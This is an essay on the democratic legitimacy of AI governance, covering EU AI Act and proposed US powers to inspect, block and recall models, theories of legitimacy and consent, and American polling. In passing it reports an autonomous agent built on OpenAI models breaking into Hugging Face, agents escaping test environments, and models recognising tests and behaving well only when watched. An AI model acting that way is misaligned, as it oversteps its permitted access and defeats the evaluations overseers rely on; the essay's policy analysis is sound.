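# Democratic legitimacy in AI governance: inspectors, courts, civil liberties and public consent

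## What powers would AI governance institutions hold, and what makes such power legitimate?

AI governance institutions are the public authorities and publicly licensed private bodies that make and enforce rules for companies developing artificial intelligence. They focus mainly on frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States that train the most capable general-purpose models. The question of democratic legitimacy is what entitles these institutions to give such companies orders, and why the companies and the public should accept those orders.

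Until 2026 the question was largely theoretical, because the main checks on frontier developers were their own voluntary commitments. On 2 August 2026 the European Union began to enforce its AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). That year, members of both parties in the US Congress introduced bills that would give federal officials similar powers. One of these bills came two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

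### Six powers

These laws and bills contain six kinds of power: to license, demand information, inspect, stop a model, punish and keep secrets.

A licensing power makes an activity unlawful until an official has approved it. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, comes close to a licence for models. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, access to a covered model before releasing it. The agency would have 30 days to examine the model, with a possible extension of 30 days, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. President Trump's executive order of 2 June provides only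 for voluntary access and expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

A legislature can also require licences for the organisations that check AI models. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would create independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that assess how well a developer manages catastrophic risk. Each would need a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce, who would first have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an IVO.

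The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, is already using its power to demand information. It sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A company that fails to answer, or answers misleadingly, risks a fine. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this power as the foundation of enforcement, since the Office cannot judge compliance without knowing what the models can do and how companies trained them.

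Inspection goes further, because officials examine the model themselves. *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model directly, either when written answers are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk, and to demand access that includes source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that access may extend to the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves), the infrastructure that hosts it, and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission may also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This protects the tests from the company being tested, but it also removes a record that the company could later use to dispute the evaluators' conduct.

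The Commission can already stop a model. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, it may keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, based on a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this statement as new in connection with actual incidents. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic risk.

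Penalties help enforce the institutions' other powers. The European Commission can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Penalties under the Kill Switch Act would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for a company that defied an emergency order, Broadband Breakfast reports. Wilful violation of an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would be a crime, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

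The power to keep secrets gets less attention than the other five. Under the US House of Representatives bill, IVO reports and supporting papers sent to the Under Secretary would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The developer would have to publish its own copy of each report, but could redact what it reasonably needed to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The bill would let federal officials, and state attorneys general who have opted in, challenge a redaction as too broad, but it doesn't give the public that right.

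The European powers are law, while the American ones are still proposals. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse when the present Congress ends, and Democrats will then take control of both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI weighed heavily in their vote.

### The technical measures that the powers serve

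Officials need to measure something about a model or a company to use these powers sensibly, and three kinds of technical measure supply most of what they need. The first, a computing threshold, determines whom the rules cover. The FRONTIER Act would apply to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, because regulators can count operations before anyone knows what the finished model can do. The count is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and the bill would let the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it, so a developer that learned to build dangerous models with less computing could fall outside the rules. The second, model evaluations, tests what a model can do and tends to do, such as whether it can help someone make a weapon, break into a computer network or evade its developer's control. Recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour,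 a problem that Rost stresses in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). The third, verification, could let parties to an agreement on AI check that the others are keeping it, for example by counting advanced chips, visiting data centres or examining records of training runs.

A measurement of this sort can show that a model is dangerous, but not whether an official has any right to switch it off.

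### The right to decide, and the belief in that right

"Legitimacy" has two senses that are easy to confuse. Normative legitimacy is an institution's right to make and enforce binding decisions, whether or not people believe it has that right. Perceived legitimacy is the belief among those governed that the institution is entitled to decide. Polls can measure perceived legitimacy, but a favorable result does not establish that an institution has the right to decide.

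Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats legitimacy as a matter of whether people believe an institution's power is rightful, and separates this from how well the institution performs. Abiri argues that social media companies gave people wider access to an audience and made it easier to organise, but still faced a crisis of legitimacy because users asked why a handful of firms should set the rules for public speech. Meta's response included an Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about content and publishes reasoned opinions. In Abiri's view, such a board can improve how the company moderates speech without justifying the company's power to do so.

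An institution's right to exercise power can differ from public belief in that right. If users came to trust the same board completely, its perceived legitimacy would be high, even though no public had authorised it or could abolish it. Conversely, a regulator created by parliamentary statute and supervised by the courts might withdraw a popular model on sound evidence that it cannot publish, and most people might tell pollsters that it had no business doing so. On most accounts, the regulator would have had the right to withdraw the model. But it would find its next order harder to enforce, and a parliament that listens to the polls might take the power away.

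Philosophers disagree about what gives an institution the right to govern, and Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) sets out several answers. For John Rawls, political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse, so those in power must be able to justify it by reasons that citizens can follow. For Joseph Raz, an authority is legitimate when people who follow its directives do better at what they already have reason to do. Others base legitimacy on the consent of the governed. A competent AI regulator with a good record might meet Raz's condition but fail Rawls's because its reasoning is classified. Even on Raz's account, people must be able to judge the regulator's record for themselves.

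David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that someone has authority over others because they know more. The fallacy is directly relevant to AI because few people understand the systems well. Evaluators who know more about a model than any minister are good people to consult, but they need something further, usually an act of authorisation such as a statute, before they may give orders.

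Democracies give binding powers to unelected experts, such as central bankers. According to the account Rost draws from the literature on delegation, this is defensible because the legislature can monitor the experts, assess their performance and revoke their powers. Each of these steps is harder when much of the evidence is secret.

### Tests for an institution

Political scientists have split the question of legitimacy into narrower tests. Fritz Scharpf, a German scholar of European government, distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from who takes part in a decision, from output legitimacy, which comes from how good the results are. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the process in between. It depends on whether officials work openly, competently and impartially, and whether they listen to those affected. In her view, good results can partly make up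 for limited participation, and vice versa. Good procedure can't make up for a lack of either, although corrupt or biased procedure can discredit both.

Accountability belongs mostly to the procedural part of legitimacy. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines it as a relationship in which one party must answer to another, which he calls a forum. The forum must have information about what the first party did, be able to question that party and demand a justification (debate), and be able to impose consequences.

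The information condition can fail even where the law is strong. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible, said in November that companies had been reporting incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments, but that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had therefore sent both companies further questions on 6 November. Virkkunen added that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. Rost finds all three conditions working in the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of medical devices that use AI, where officials publish summaries of their decisions, advisory committees question the evidence and the agency can order a recall. The agency's job is easier than the AI Office's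 because most of those devices do one narrow task that a reviewer can assess.

In these examples the developer answers to the regulator. But a regulator can be strict with companies while answering to no one, so it must also be accountable to somebody, perhaps a parliament, a court or an auditor.

Under the philosopher Philip Pettit's more demanding test, a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in her life, even if that power is never used. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because everything depends on the master's mood. Pettit calls this condition domination. The remedy is control by the people affected, who must be able in practice to challenge and overturn decisions. Rost applies the test to COMPAS, a proprietary program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Defendants cannot examine the program that contributes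 to their sentence, and they can challenge it only through an ordinary appeal.

Rost examined six arrangements, from COMPAS to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers, and found that legitimacy and non-domination came under strain more consistently than the ability to correct a system. The finding is tentative, partly because one author devised the framework and made every rating. The arrangements that govern the most capable systems also tend to be the newest and weakest, so poor design could explain the strain as easily as the technology could.

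### One invented inspectorate

In a hypothetical country, parliament creates a Frontier Model Inspectorate. The main parties put the proposal in their manifestos, a committee holds four months of public hearings, and the bill passes by 310 votes to 90. The Inspectorate may test any model above a computing threshold and order its developer to withdraw it. The director decides alone, gives no reasons and can keep an order in force indefinitely, and no court may hear an appeal. Once a year she reports to a parliamentary committee, which can question her but cannot dismiss her, cut her budget or reverse an order. In three years she orders the withdrawal of two models. Scientists with security clearance later read the files and agree that both models could have helped an amateur make a pathogen. Seven in ten citizens say they trust the Inspectorate.

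The Inspectorate does well on input legitimacy, since voters had a say and their representatives approved its powers in the open. It also seems to do well on output legitimacy, though there are only two cases to judge by. It does poorly on throughput legitimacy because a developer cannot learn what standard its model failed to meet, so neither it nor its competitors can do better next time. The Inspectorate meets Bovens's condition of debate but not that of consequences. It meets the information condition only in part, because the committee knows only what the director chooses to put in her report.

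The Inspectorate does worst on Pettit's test, and the director's good record does not help. A developer she has never interfered with, and a hospital that relies on that developer's model, keep what they have only while she remains well disposed. Her successor will inherit the same powers and may be less scrupulous. The figure of seven in ten citizens is evidence of perceived legitimacy. A follower of Pettit would deny that the Inspectorate has a full right to its powers however high that figure rose, while someone who judged by results alone would probably accept that it does.

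Suppose parliament then reforms the Inspectorate. The director must publish her methods and give written reasons, an order lapses after three months unless she makes a fresh case, a judge can overturn it, and the committee can remove her. Throughput, accountability and non-domination all improve. But the evaluators still rely on tests that a model can recognise. They clear a model that behaves well only when tested, and sixty people die. The institution has failed on output even though nobody broke a rule.

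If the country's largest developers set up the same body by contract instead of by statute, with the same judge-like panel and published methods, it would lack input legitimacy even if it caught every dangerous model. The public would not have authorised the body and could not change its mandate, and a developer that disliked a ruling could let its contract expire.

Under the reforms, published methods would show developers what to prepare for, and a dangerous model may stay in use while a hearing takes place. Parliament could let an order take effect immediately, and a judge with clearance to read the secret evidence could hear the appeal afterwards. A developer that won its appeal would still have lost some weeks of revenue, and the public, unable to see the evidence, would have to trust the judge's decision.

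## Does governing AI need the public's explicit consent?

The reformed Inspectorate is backed by a statute, a judge and a parliamentary committee, but no citizen has personally agreed to obey its orders or to bear the risks of the models it clears. If power is legitimate only when each person under it has agreed to it, neither the Inspectorate nor any other regulator has a right to act. Most philosophers reject that conclusion, but they disagree about what can replace individual agreement when a decision affects everyone.

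### Actual, tacit and hypothetical consent

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can be subject to another's political power without consenting to it. Actual consent is an explicit act, such as an immigrant's oath of allegiance on becoming a citizen, but most people born in a country never perform one. Locke therefore added tacit consent, which people give by their conduct. In his view, anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or travels on its roads has agreed to obey its laws for as long as they stay.

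David Hume replied in 1748 that a poor labourer who speaks no foreign language has no real choice about leaving his country. He compared the argument to claiming that a man who wakes up on a ship at sea accepts the captain's authority by not jumping overboard. In 1979 the American philosopher A. John Simmons set out conditions that silence must meet to count as consent. People must know that someone is asking for their agreement, they must have enough time and an easy way to object, and objecting must not harm them too much. Simmons concluded that most people have never consented to their governments, and that even a good government has no general right to their obedience.

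Using AI meets these conditions no better than living in a country does. Someone who accepts a chatbot's terms of service makes a contract with the company, but does not agree to the risk that a later model will help a stranger make a pathogen. A neighbour who has never used a chatbot faces the same risk, and neither can escape it by closing an account or moving abroad.

Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under suitable conditions. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing their own wealth, talents or beliefs, so that nobody could choose rules that favored themselves. A legislator could test an AI law similarly, by asking whether she would accept it if she didn't know whether she was a shareholder in the developer, a patient the model might cure or a victim of its failure. But as the legal philosopher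 Ronald Dworkin objected, an imaginary contract binds nobody. It can show that a rule is fair, but it doesn't give anyone the right to impose it.

### What takes the place of unanimous agreement

A surgeon can operate only on patients who consent, but the developer of a powerful model cannot expose only willing people to its risks. If everyone's consent were required, a single objector could stop the model. Yet a ban would also affect people who have not consented to it, including patients who might have lived if the model had found a treatment. Whatever the government decides, it imposes something on someone who objects. Children and future generations cannot consent to either course.

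Locke saw part of this difficulty. In his account, people agree unanimously only once, to form a political community. The majority decides from then on, because a body that needed everyone's agreement could hardly ever act. Many later theorists, including David Estlund, dropped the founding agreement and looked for legitimacy in how a community makes its decisions. According to Enoch's *On Estlund's democratic authority*, Estlund defines a state as legitimate when the process that produced its commands makes it permissible for the state to issue and enforce them.

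Others have narrowed what a government needs to show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the liberty to issue and enforce directives from the power to impose moral duties on people. Buchanan's *Political Legitimacy and Democracy* (2002) likewise distinguishes legitimacy from authority and argues that legitimacy matters more when we judge political power. On this view, an official who shuts down a dangerous model must justify using the state's force against the company, but she doesn't have to show that every citizen has a duty to obey her, a claim consent theorists found so hard to establish.

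### A 1 per cent chance of catastrophe

Suppose a country of 50 million people, 40 million of them adults, must decide whether a developer may release a model. Everyone agrees that the release has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that kills one person in ten, and a 99 per cent chance of leading to medical discoveries that save 80,000 lives.

Individual consent rules out the release. Even if only one adult in a million objects, there will be 40 refusals, and one is enough.

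If 22 million adults vote for the release and 18 million vote against it, majority rule permits it, and the losing side must bear the risk unwillingly. A defender of majority rule would answer that letting the minority win would give each of its votes more weight than a vote on the other side. This is a good answer when the question is where to build a road, but it is less convincing when the losers might die, which is one reason many constitutions protect certain rights from majority vote.

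Someone who judges a decision by whether the procedure was fair needs more than these figures. She would ask whether the government published the evidence, heard objections, gave everyone an equal say through their representatives and allowed people to challenge the result. She would accept a release that parliament approved in this way, but reject the same release if the developer's board approved it in private, however carefully the board studied the risk. However, a release approved through a fair procedure can still lead to 5 million deaths.

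A 1 per cent chance of 5 million deaths amounts to 50,000 expected deaths, and a 99 per cent chance of saving 80,000 people amounts to 79,200 expected lives saved. Judged by expected outcome, the release saves a net 29,200 lives. But if the risk is above about 1.6 per cent, expected deaths exceed expected lives saved. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented event to within half a percentage point, so in practice the decision is made by whoever supplies the estimate.

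The calculation also treats each release on its own. If the government approves ten models, each with the same independent 1 per cent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. After 69 models, it exceeds one half. Voters who would accept the risk from one model might well reject a policy of approving every model with that risk, so it matters whether the government asks them about the model or the policy.

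### Is ordinary delegation enough?

Governments already impose risks without asking for each person's consent. Legislatures authorise agencies to license nuclear power stations and approve drugs, and voters can replace the legislators. Himmelreich's *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022) defends this kind of arrangement against calls to involve more people directly in more decisions about AI. He argues that wider participation duplicates existing institutions and uses so many resources that it creates injustices. A lobbyist can attend every hearing, for example, while a nurse who works nights may attend none. Himmelreich also argues that wider participation meets no real demand for legitimation, has its own moral blind spots and is the wrong response to the injustices behind the calls for it. He would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. For the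 Inspectorate, that could mean published methods and a director whom parliament can dismiss, but no public vote on each model.

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) examines automated decision systems, such as programs that help decide who gets a job or who stays in jail before trial. It argues that the right way to make a power legitimate depends on the kind of power and how burdensome the process would be. This supports Himmelreich on most uses of AI, where the burden of a public consultation would outweigh its benefits. It supports him less on a decision that could kill millions of people, which could justify a much more burdensome process.

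Public ignorance is the best objection to delegation, though people usually cite it as an argument against participation too. Voters who cannot judge a model will struggle to judge the people who regulate it. Elections also combine many issues, so a vote for a congressional candidate does not show whether the voter wants an AI inspectorate or lower taxes. Legislators may know little more than voters, and may rely on developers to inform them. Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, describe a growing narrative that AI is too complex, and politics too cumbersome, for ill-informed officials to regulate on their own. They note that OpenAI's chief executive advised a US Senate subcommittee in public and met American lawmakers and European leaders in private.

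To supervise an AI regulator, voters need to know what it decided, why, and what happened next. They don't need to understand how the models work, just as they don't need to understand chemistry to notice that a drug agency has failed. Bogiatzis-Gibbons points out in *Beyond Individual Accountability* that official disclosures are often too numerous and complex for individuals to use, so a democracy needs civil-society groups that can interpret them. The case for delegation therefore depends on the quality of the information that reaches these groups. The FRONTIER Act's secrecy provisions would weaken that case unless the redacted reports that developers publish contain the information these groups need.

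### The case for a further public decision

In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2024) call for a "democratic greenlight", a decision by the public on whether to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all. Better information alone would not satisfy them. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Alex Pascal worked on AI policy in the Biden White House. They define AGI as a system that can perform any human cognitive function at least as well as the median person. They argue that AGI could disrupt economies and politics more than any earlier invention, so in a democracy people should decide together, as equals, whether to build it. At present, a few people at a few companies are making that choice, and laws that put guardrails around development would leave it with them. Lazar and Pascal cite human cloning as proof that societies can decline to develop a technology.

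Their argument applies even if AGI is safe. If AGI governed better than people do, people would be tempted to let it carry out their policies, then choose which problems to work on, and finally set their priorities. Technical controls would not prevent this, because experience with automation suggests that people overseeing a machine tend to fail at critical moments. Lazar has also argued, in work that Abiri draws on, that those who design and deploy automated systems owe the public an explanation. That explanation must be good enough for a reasonable person to judge whether the systems' power over them is legitimate.

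Erman and Furendal focus on who has authorised the decision-makers. In their terms, a "democratic agent" decides for people who have authorised it to do so. The authorisation can be direct, as when EU citizens elect the European Parliament, or indirect, as when elected governments appoint the European Commission. A technology company that helps to write the rules represents only itself. It may strengthen democratic values by being open and accountable, but that does not give it the right to decide for others. Private bodies can acquire authority by delegation, as the International Committee of the Red Cross did through the Geneva Conventions, which give it a mandate to monitor compliance with humanitarian law. In *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy*, Erman and Furendal (2026) develop the idea of a "chain of legitimacy" and argue that global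 AI governance needs robust legal frameworks.

These positions are closer to Himmelreich's than they sound. Erman and Furendal accept indirect authorisation, so on their account the EU's AI Office could have a valid mandate without a referendum, while an evaluator hired voluntarily by a developer would have no mandate. Lazar and Pascal ask for more, since they want the public to decide explicitly whether AGI should exist. A legislature that passes a law on testing models has not obviously decided that question. But Lazar and Pascal do not specify what form the decision should take, and a statute passed after an election fought on the issue might be enough.

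The powerful can also easily control public participation. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) discusses several company projects, including one in which Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude. In such exercises the company chooses the questions, decides which answers are feasible and can leave out anything that threatens its business. The paper cites interviews with people who work on AI, which suggest that commercial laboratories tend to consult the public quickly and on narrow points, and seldom let it help set the agenda. Lazar and Pascal make the same criticism when they distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control. By contrast, *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) treats these projects as promising first steps, above all for decisions that affect society as a whole.

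Cohen and Suzor still want participation, but they also want outsiders to be able to challenge a company's decisions. That requires the ability to organise, a separation of powers and sources of information that the company does not control. Their evidence comes mostly from exercises that companies ran, so it applies less to a citizens' assembly that a parliament commissions and must answer. A government could still rig such an assembly's agenda, but opposition parties would have a reason to expose it.

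Another obstacle is that AI systems increasingly influence what people read and believe. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* warns that they may shape the preferences that a democratic process is supposed to discover. If developers' products had helped to persuade voters that AGI was safe, a vote in favour would be poor evidence of consent. But such influence would undermine an ordinary election as much as a special vote, so it is a reason to protect public debate rather than skip it. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) examine eight common arguments against democratising AI in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* and conclude that all rest on misconceptions, although they accept that democratisation may have real drawbacks.

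### Acting first and asking afterwards

Elections, hearings and assemblies take months or years. *Institutional Coordination for AI Governance* uses the term "exponential gap" for the growing mismatch between fast-moving technology and slower democratic decisions. When the danger is immediate, waiting for consent can defeat the purpose of seeking it. A firefighter breaks down a door without asking the owner, who would want her to. Locke insisted on consent, but he also gave rulers a "prerogative" to act for the public good without legal authority, and sometimes against the law, because legislatures are slow and cannot foresee every danger.

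AI fits this argument well in some respects. Software can copy itself within seconds, and an agent that breaks into other computers, as one built on OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, may spread before a parliament can meet. Few people have the skill to recognise the danger, so experts must at least raise the alarm. But inferring from their skill that they may also give orders would commit what Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy. In *Political Authority and Expertise*, Peter quotes a critic of Joseph Raz who holds that directives bind people only if whoever issues them has the standing to hold those people accountable. A statute could give evaluators that standing in advance by specifying who may declare an emergency and what they may then do.

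Public approval after a decision is meaningful only if the public can still reverse the decision. If an official suspends a model and parliament disagrees a month later, the developer can switch it back on. The developer will have lost money, and hospitals or businesses that relied on the model may have been harmed, but most of the decision can be reversed. Releasing a model's weights can't be reversed, because nobody can recall the copies. The country in the example also couldn't hold a useful vote on the 1 per cent risk after 5 million people had died. The need to act quickly therefore justifies stopping a model before debating it, but not rushing out a dangerous model because a rival might release one sooner. Governments and companies could easily describe that as an emergency too.

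Emergencies also tend to last. The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 ends a declared emergency after a year unless the president renews it, and requires each chamber of Congress to consider every six months whether to end it. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors were still renewing it more than forty years later. Congress ignored its duty to hold these reviews for decades. The time limit failed because the president, who held the emergency powers, could extend them alone, and because inaction by Congress did not end the emergency.

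In 2004 Bruce Ackerman, an American constitutional lawyer, proposed that emergency powers should lapse unless the legislature votes to extend them, with each extension needing a larger majority than the last, rising eventually to 80 per cent. A small minority could then end the emergency, so a government would have to persuade its opponents that the danger was real. The rule suits a sudden attack better than a permanent hazard. If the danger from AI models is permanent, a regulator needs powers under ordinary law, and officials who keep calling it an emergency are avoiding the debate that such a law would require.

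### The regulator as the larger threat

Libertarians and decentralists object to the power itself, whoever approves it. A company that makes a bad decision can lose customers to a competitor, but a national regulator has no competitor and can call on the police and the courts. A regulator with access to every advanced model could pass what it learned to the intelligence services, protect established companies from new ones or punish developers whose products generate criticism of the government. Critics also fear that controls on AI would spread from developers to everyone else, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's discussion of near-total surveillance as a defence against catastrophic technologies has done little to reassure them. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, favours defensive technologies that make people safer without a central authority deciding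 for them.

Democratic approval does not answer these worries, since a majority can oppress people too. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, criticises a "homogenizing" idea of democracy that aims to discover the majority's values and press everyone else to live by them. A public vote on what a model may say about religion could do that. A vote on whether a model may help to make pathogens is less worrying, because a ban would protect people with very different beliefs from the same harm. The objection is therefore a good reason to limit a regulator to catastrophic risks, but not to do without one.

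Without a regulator, companies would hold much of the power that the critics fear. In *AGI, governments, and free societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) build on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that freedom survives only in a "narrow corridor" between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak. They warn that AGI could produce either a "despotic Leviathan" that watches and controls its citizens or an "absent Leviathan" that loses its legitimacy to private actors with their own AGI.

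A libertarian might reply that developers own their models and need nobody's permission to use them. Bogiatzis-Gibbons answers that AI systems are joint products. They often contain open-source software and technologies developed with public subsidies, and some were trained on unjustly acquired data. These facts weaken a claim to absolute ownership, but they would also weaken the claims of many other companies.

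Robert Nozick's libertarian theory offers a better answer. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he defended a minimal state but allowed it to prohibit activities that put others at serious risk, as long as it compensated people who lost out from the ban. A developer that exposes 50 million people to a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe does so without their consent, and anyone who takes individual consent seriously should object to that before objecting to the official who stops it. The official needs public authorisation and firm limits on her power, but the developer has no better claim than she does to decide for everyone.

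### People outside the countries that build AI

So far, "the public" has meant the citizens of one country. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, use a novel to show why this may be too narrow. In the novel, a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, which improves the climate in some countries and brings worse storms to others. Even if every American approved, the people under those storms would have had no say. According to the all-affected principle, everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it, whereas the all-subjected principle gives a say in making a law only to those it binds.

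The all-subjected principle produces odd results for AI, although it looks more cautious. The EU's AI Act binds American developers, so their staff in California might claim a say in EU lawmaking. More generally, Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) notes that states often bind foreigners by laws that those foreigners had no part in making. But a farmer in Kenya whom a failed model could kill would have no claim, because no American or European law on AI binds him. Goodin and Arrhenius, in *Enfranchising all subjected* (2024), find serious difficulties even in the best version of the principle. They suggest treating it as one part of the all-affected principle, since being subject to a law is one way of being affected.

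The all-affected principle would include the farmer, but it is hard to say whom it would exclude. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether it covers people whom a decision actually affects, probably affects or possibly affects. If it covers only those actually affected, nobody can draw up the list of voters in advance, because the effects depend on what the voters decide. Goodin therefore includes everyone whose interests a decision might affect, which in practice means giving everyone in the world a vote, through representatives. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that this is the only coherent reading, but argues that it defeats the principle's purpose of drawing boundaries between electorates. The paper adds that if the right to take part depends on people's interests, those with more at stake might deserve more votes.

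Who gets to vote can reverse a decision. Suppose the country in the example has a neighbour with 20 million people, 16 million of them adults, who share the risk but will get none of the new medicines. If the neighbour's adults can vote and all oppose the release, it loses by 34 million to 22 million. Including the neighbour also adds 20,000 expected deaths, for a total of 70,000, but the release is still expected to save 9,200 more lives than it takes. Someone who counted only expected lives would therefore approve it even though every adult in the neighbouring country objected.

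Bogiatzis-Gibbons points out that states are very unlikely to give foreigners a vote, and a worldwide electorate would put each country's laws in the hands of people who mostly live elsewhere. But Fung and Gray describe weaker kinds of influence, such as the right to speak before a decision or a legal duty on officials to consider effects on outsiders. They also suggest using the all-affected principle to identify decisions that should be investigated because something may be wrong, namely those that seriously harm people who have no influence over them. AI would already call for such an investigation. According to a United Nations paper, many developing countries have a large stake in AI's future but little influence over it, while developed countries direct the main international initiatives. Treaties could give developing countries' governments a vote on common rules. Until then, a state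 that is about to approve a dangerous model could publish an assessment of the risks abroad and let foreign governments contest it, without giving them a veto.

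## What do polls and citizens' assemblies show about public consent?

No country has held a referendum on how to govern advanced AI. The evidence about what people would accept comes from opinion polls (most of them American), elections fought mainly over other issues, and small groups of citizens who met to study the subject and give advice.

### Majorities for regulation and for a pause

In a September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, eight in ten American adults said the federal government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) adds that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow.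 About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans.

Polls on particular powers find larger majorities. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,690 adults, of whom 89 per cent wanted companies to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems, 89 per cent wanted independent review of those systems before deployment, and 80 per cent wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky one. The bills before Congress would create powers much like those for review and blocking, but they match the demand for published results less well because of the FRONTIER Act's secrecy provisions.

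Support for a pause is lower and depends on what would be paused. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favoured a pause to allow time for safeguards. Austin describes the pause as covering both AI development and data centre construction. If the Journal asked about both in one question, someone who only wanted to stop a data centre near her home could have said yes, so the 63 per cent may overstate support for pausing AI development.

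A CNBC poll of 1,000 registered voters, conducted between 14 and 18 October, came closer to asking about the models alone. According to UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes*, 52 per cent wanted companies to pause the development of advanced AI until Congress adopts safety rules, and 32 per cent wanted them to continue so that the United States does not fall behind China. The margin of error was 3.1 points, so support for the pause could be just under half. Among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, 27 per cent wanted a pause and nearly 55 per cent wanted development to continue while Congress prepared its rules.

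### How the question changes the answer

Pollsters get different results depending on which drawback of regulation they mention. In a Quinnipiac University poll that Austin cites, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Napolitan News Service (2026) mentioned a more specific drawback when it surveyed 1,000 registered voters in March. It asked whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might allow a country like China to take the lead. Limited regulation was the bigger risk according to 43 per cent, while 33 per cent said strict rules were and 23 per cent were not sure.

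*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. This suggests that mentioning China does not by itself halve support for regulation. However, "a careful approach" is easier to agree with than "strict government regulations", and it commits nobody to anything. The cautious answer came first in all three polls that mentioned China, with 80, 52 and 43 per cent. The lead for caution therefore looks solid, but its size depends heavily on the wording. A cleaner test would put two versions of one question to random halves of the same sample.

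The answers a poll offers also matter. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports a July HarrisX poll in which 56 per cent of 2,011 voters viewed AI favourably and 36 per cent unfavourably. Four months earlier, an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters had found 26 per cent favourable and 46 per cent negative (The Washington Times, 2026). That leaves 28 per cent of NBC's sample in neither camp, compared with 8 per cent of HarrisX's. Even if all of NBC's undecided voters had viewed AI favourably, the favourable share would have been only 54 per cent, so differences in the samples or the preceding questions must explain some of the gap.

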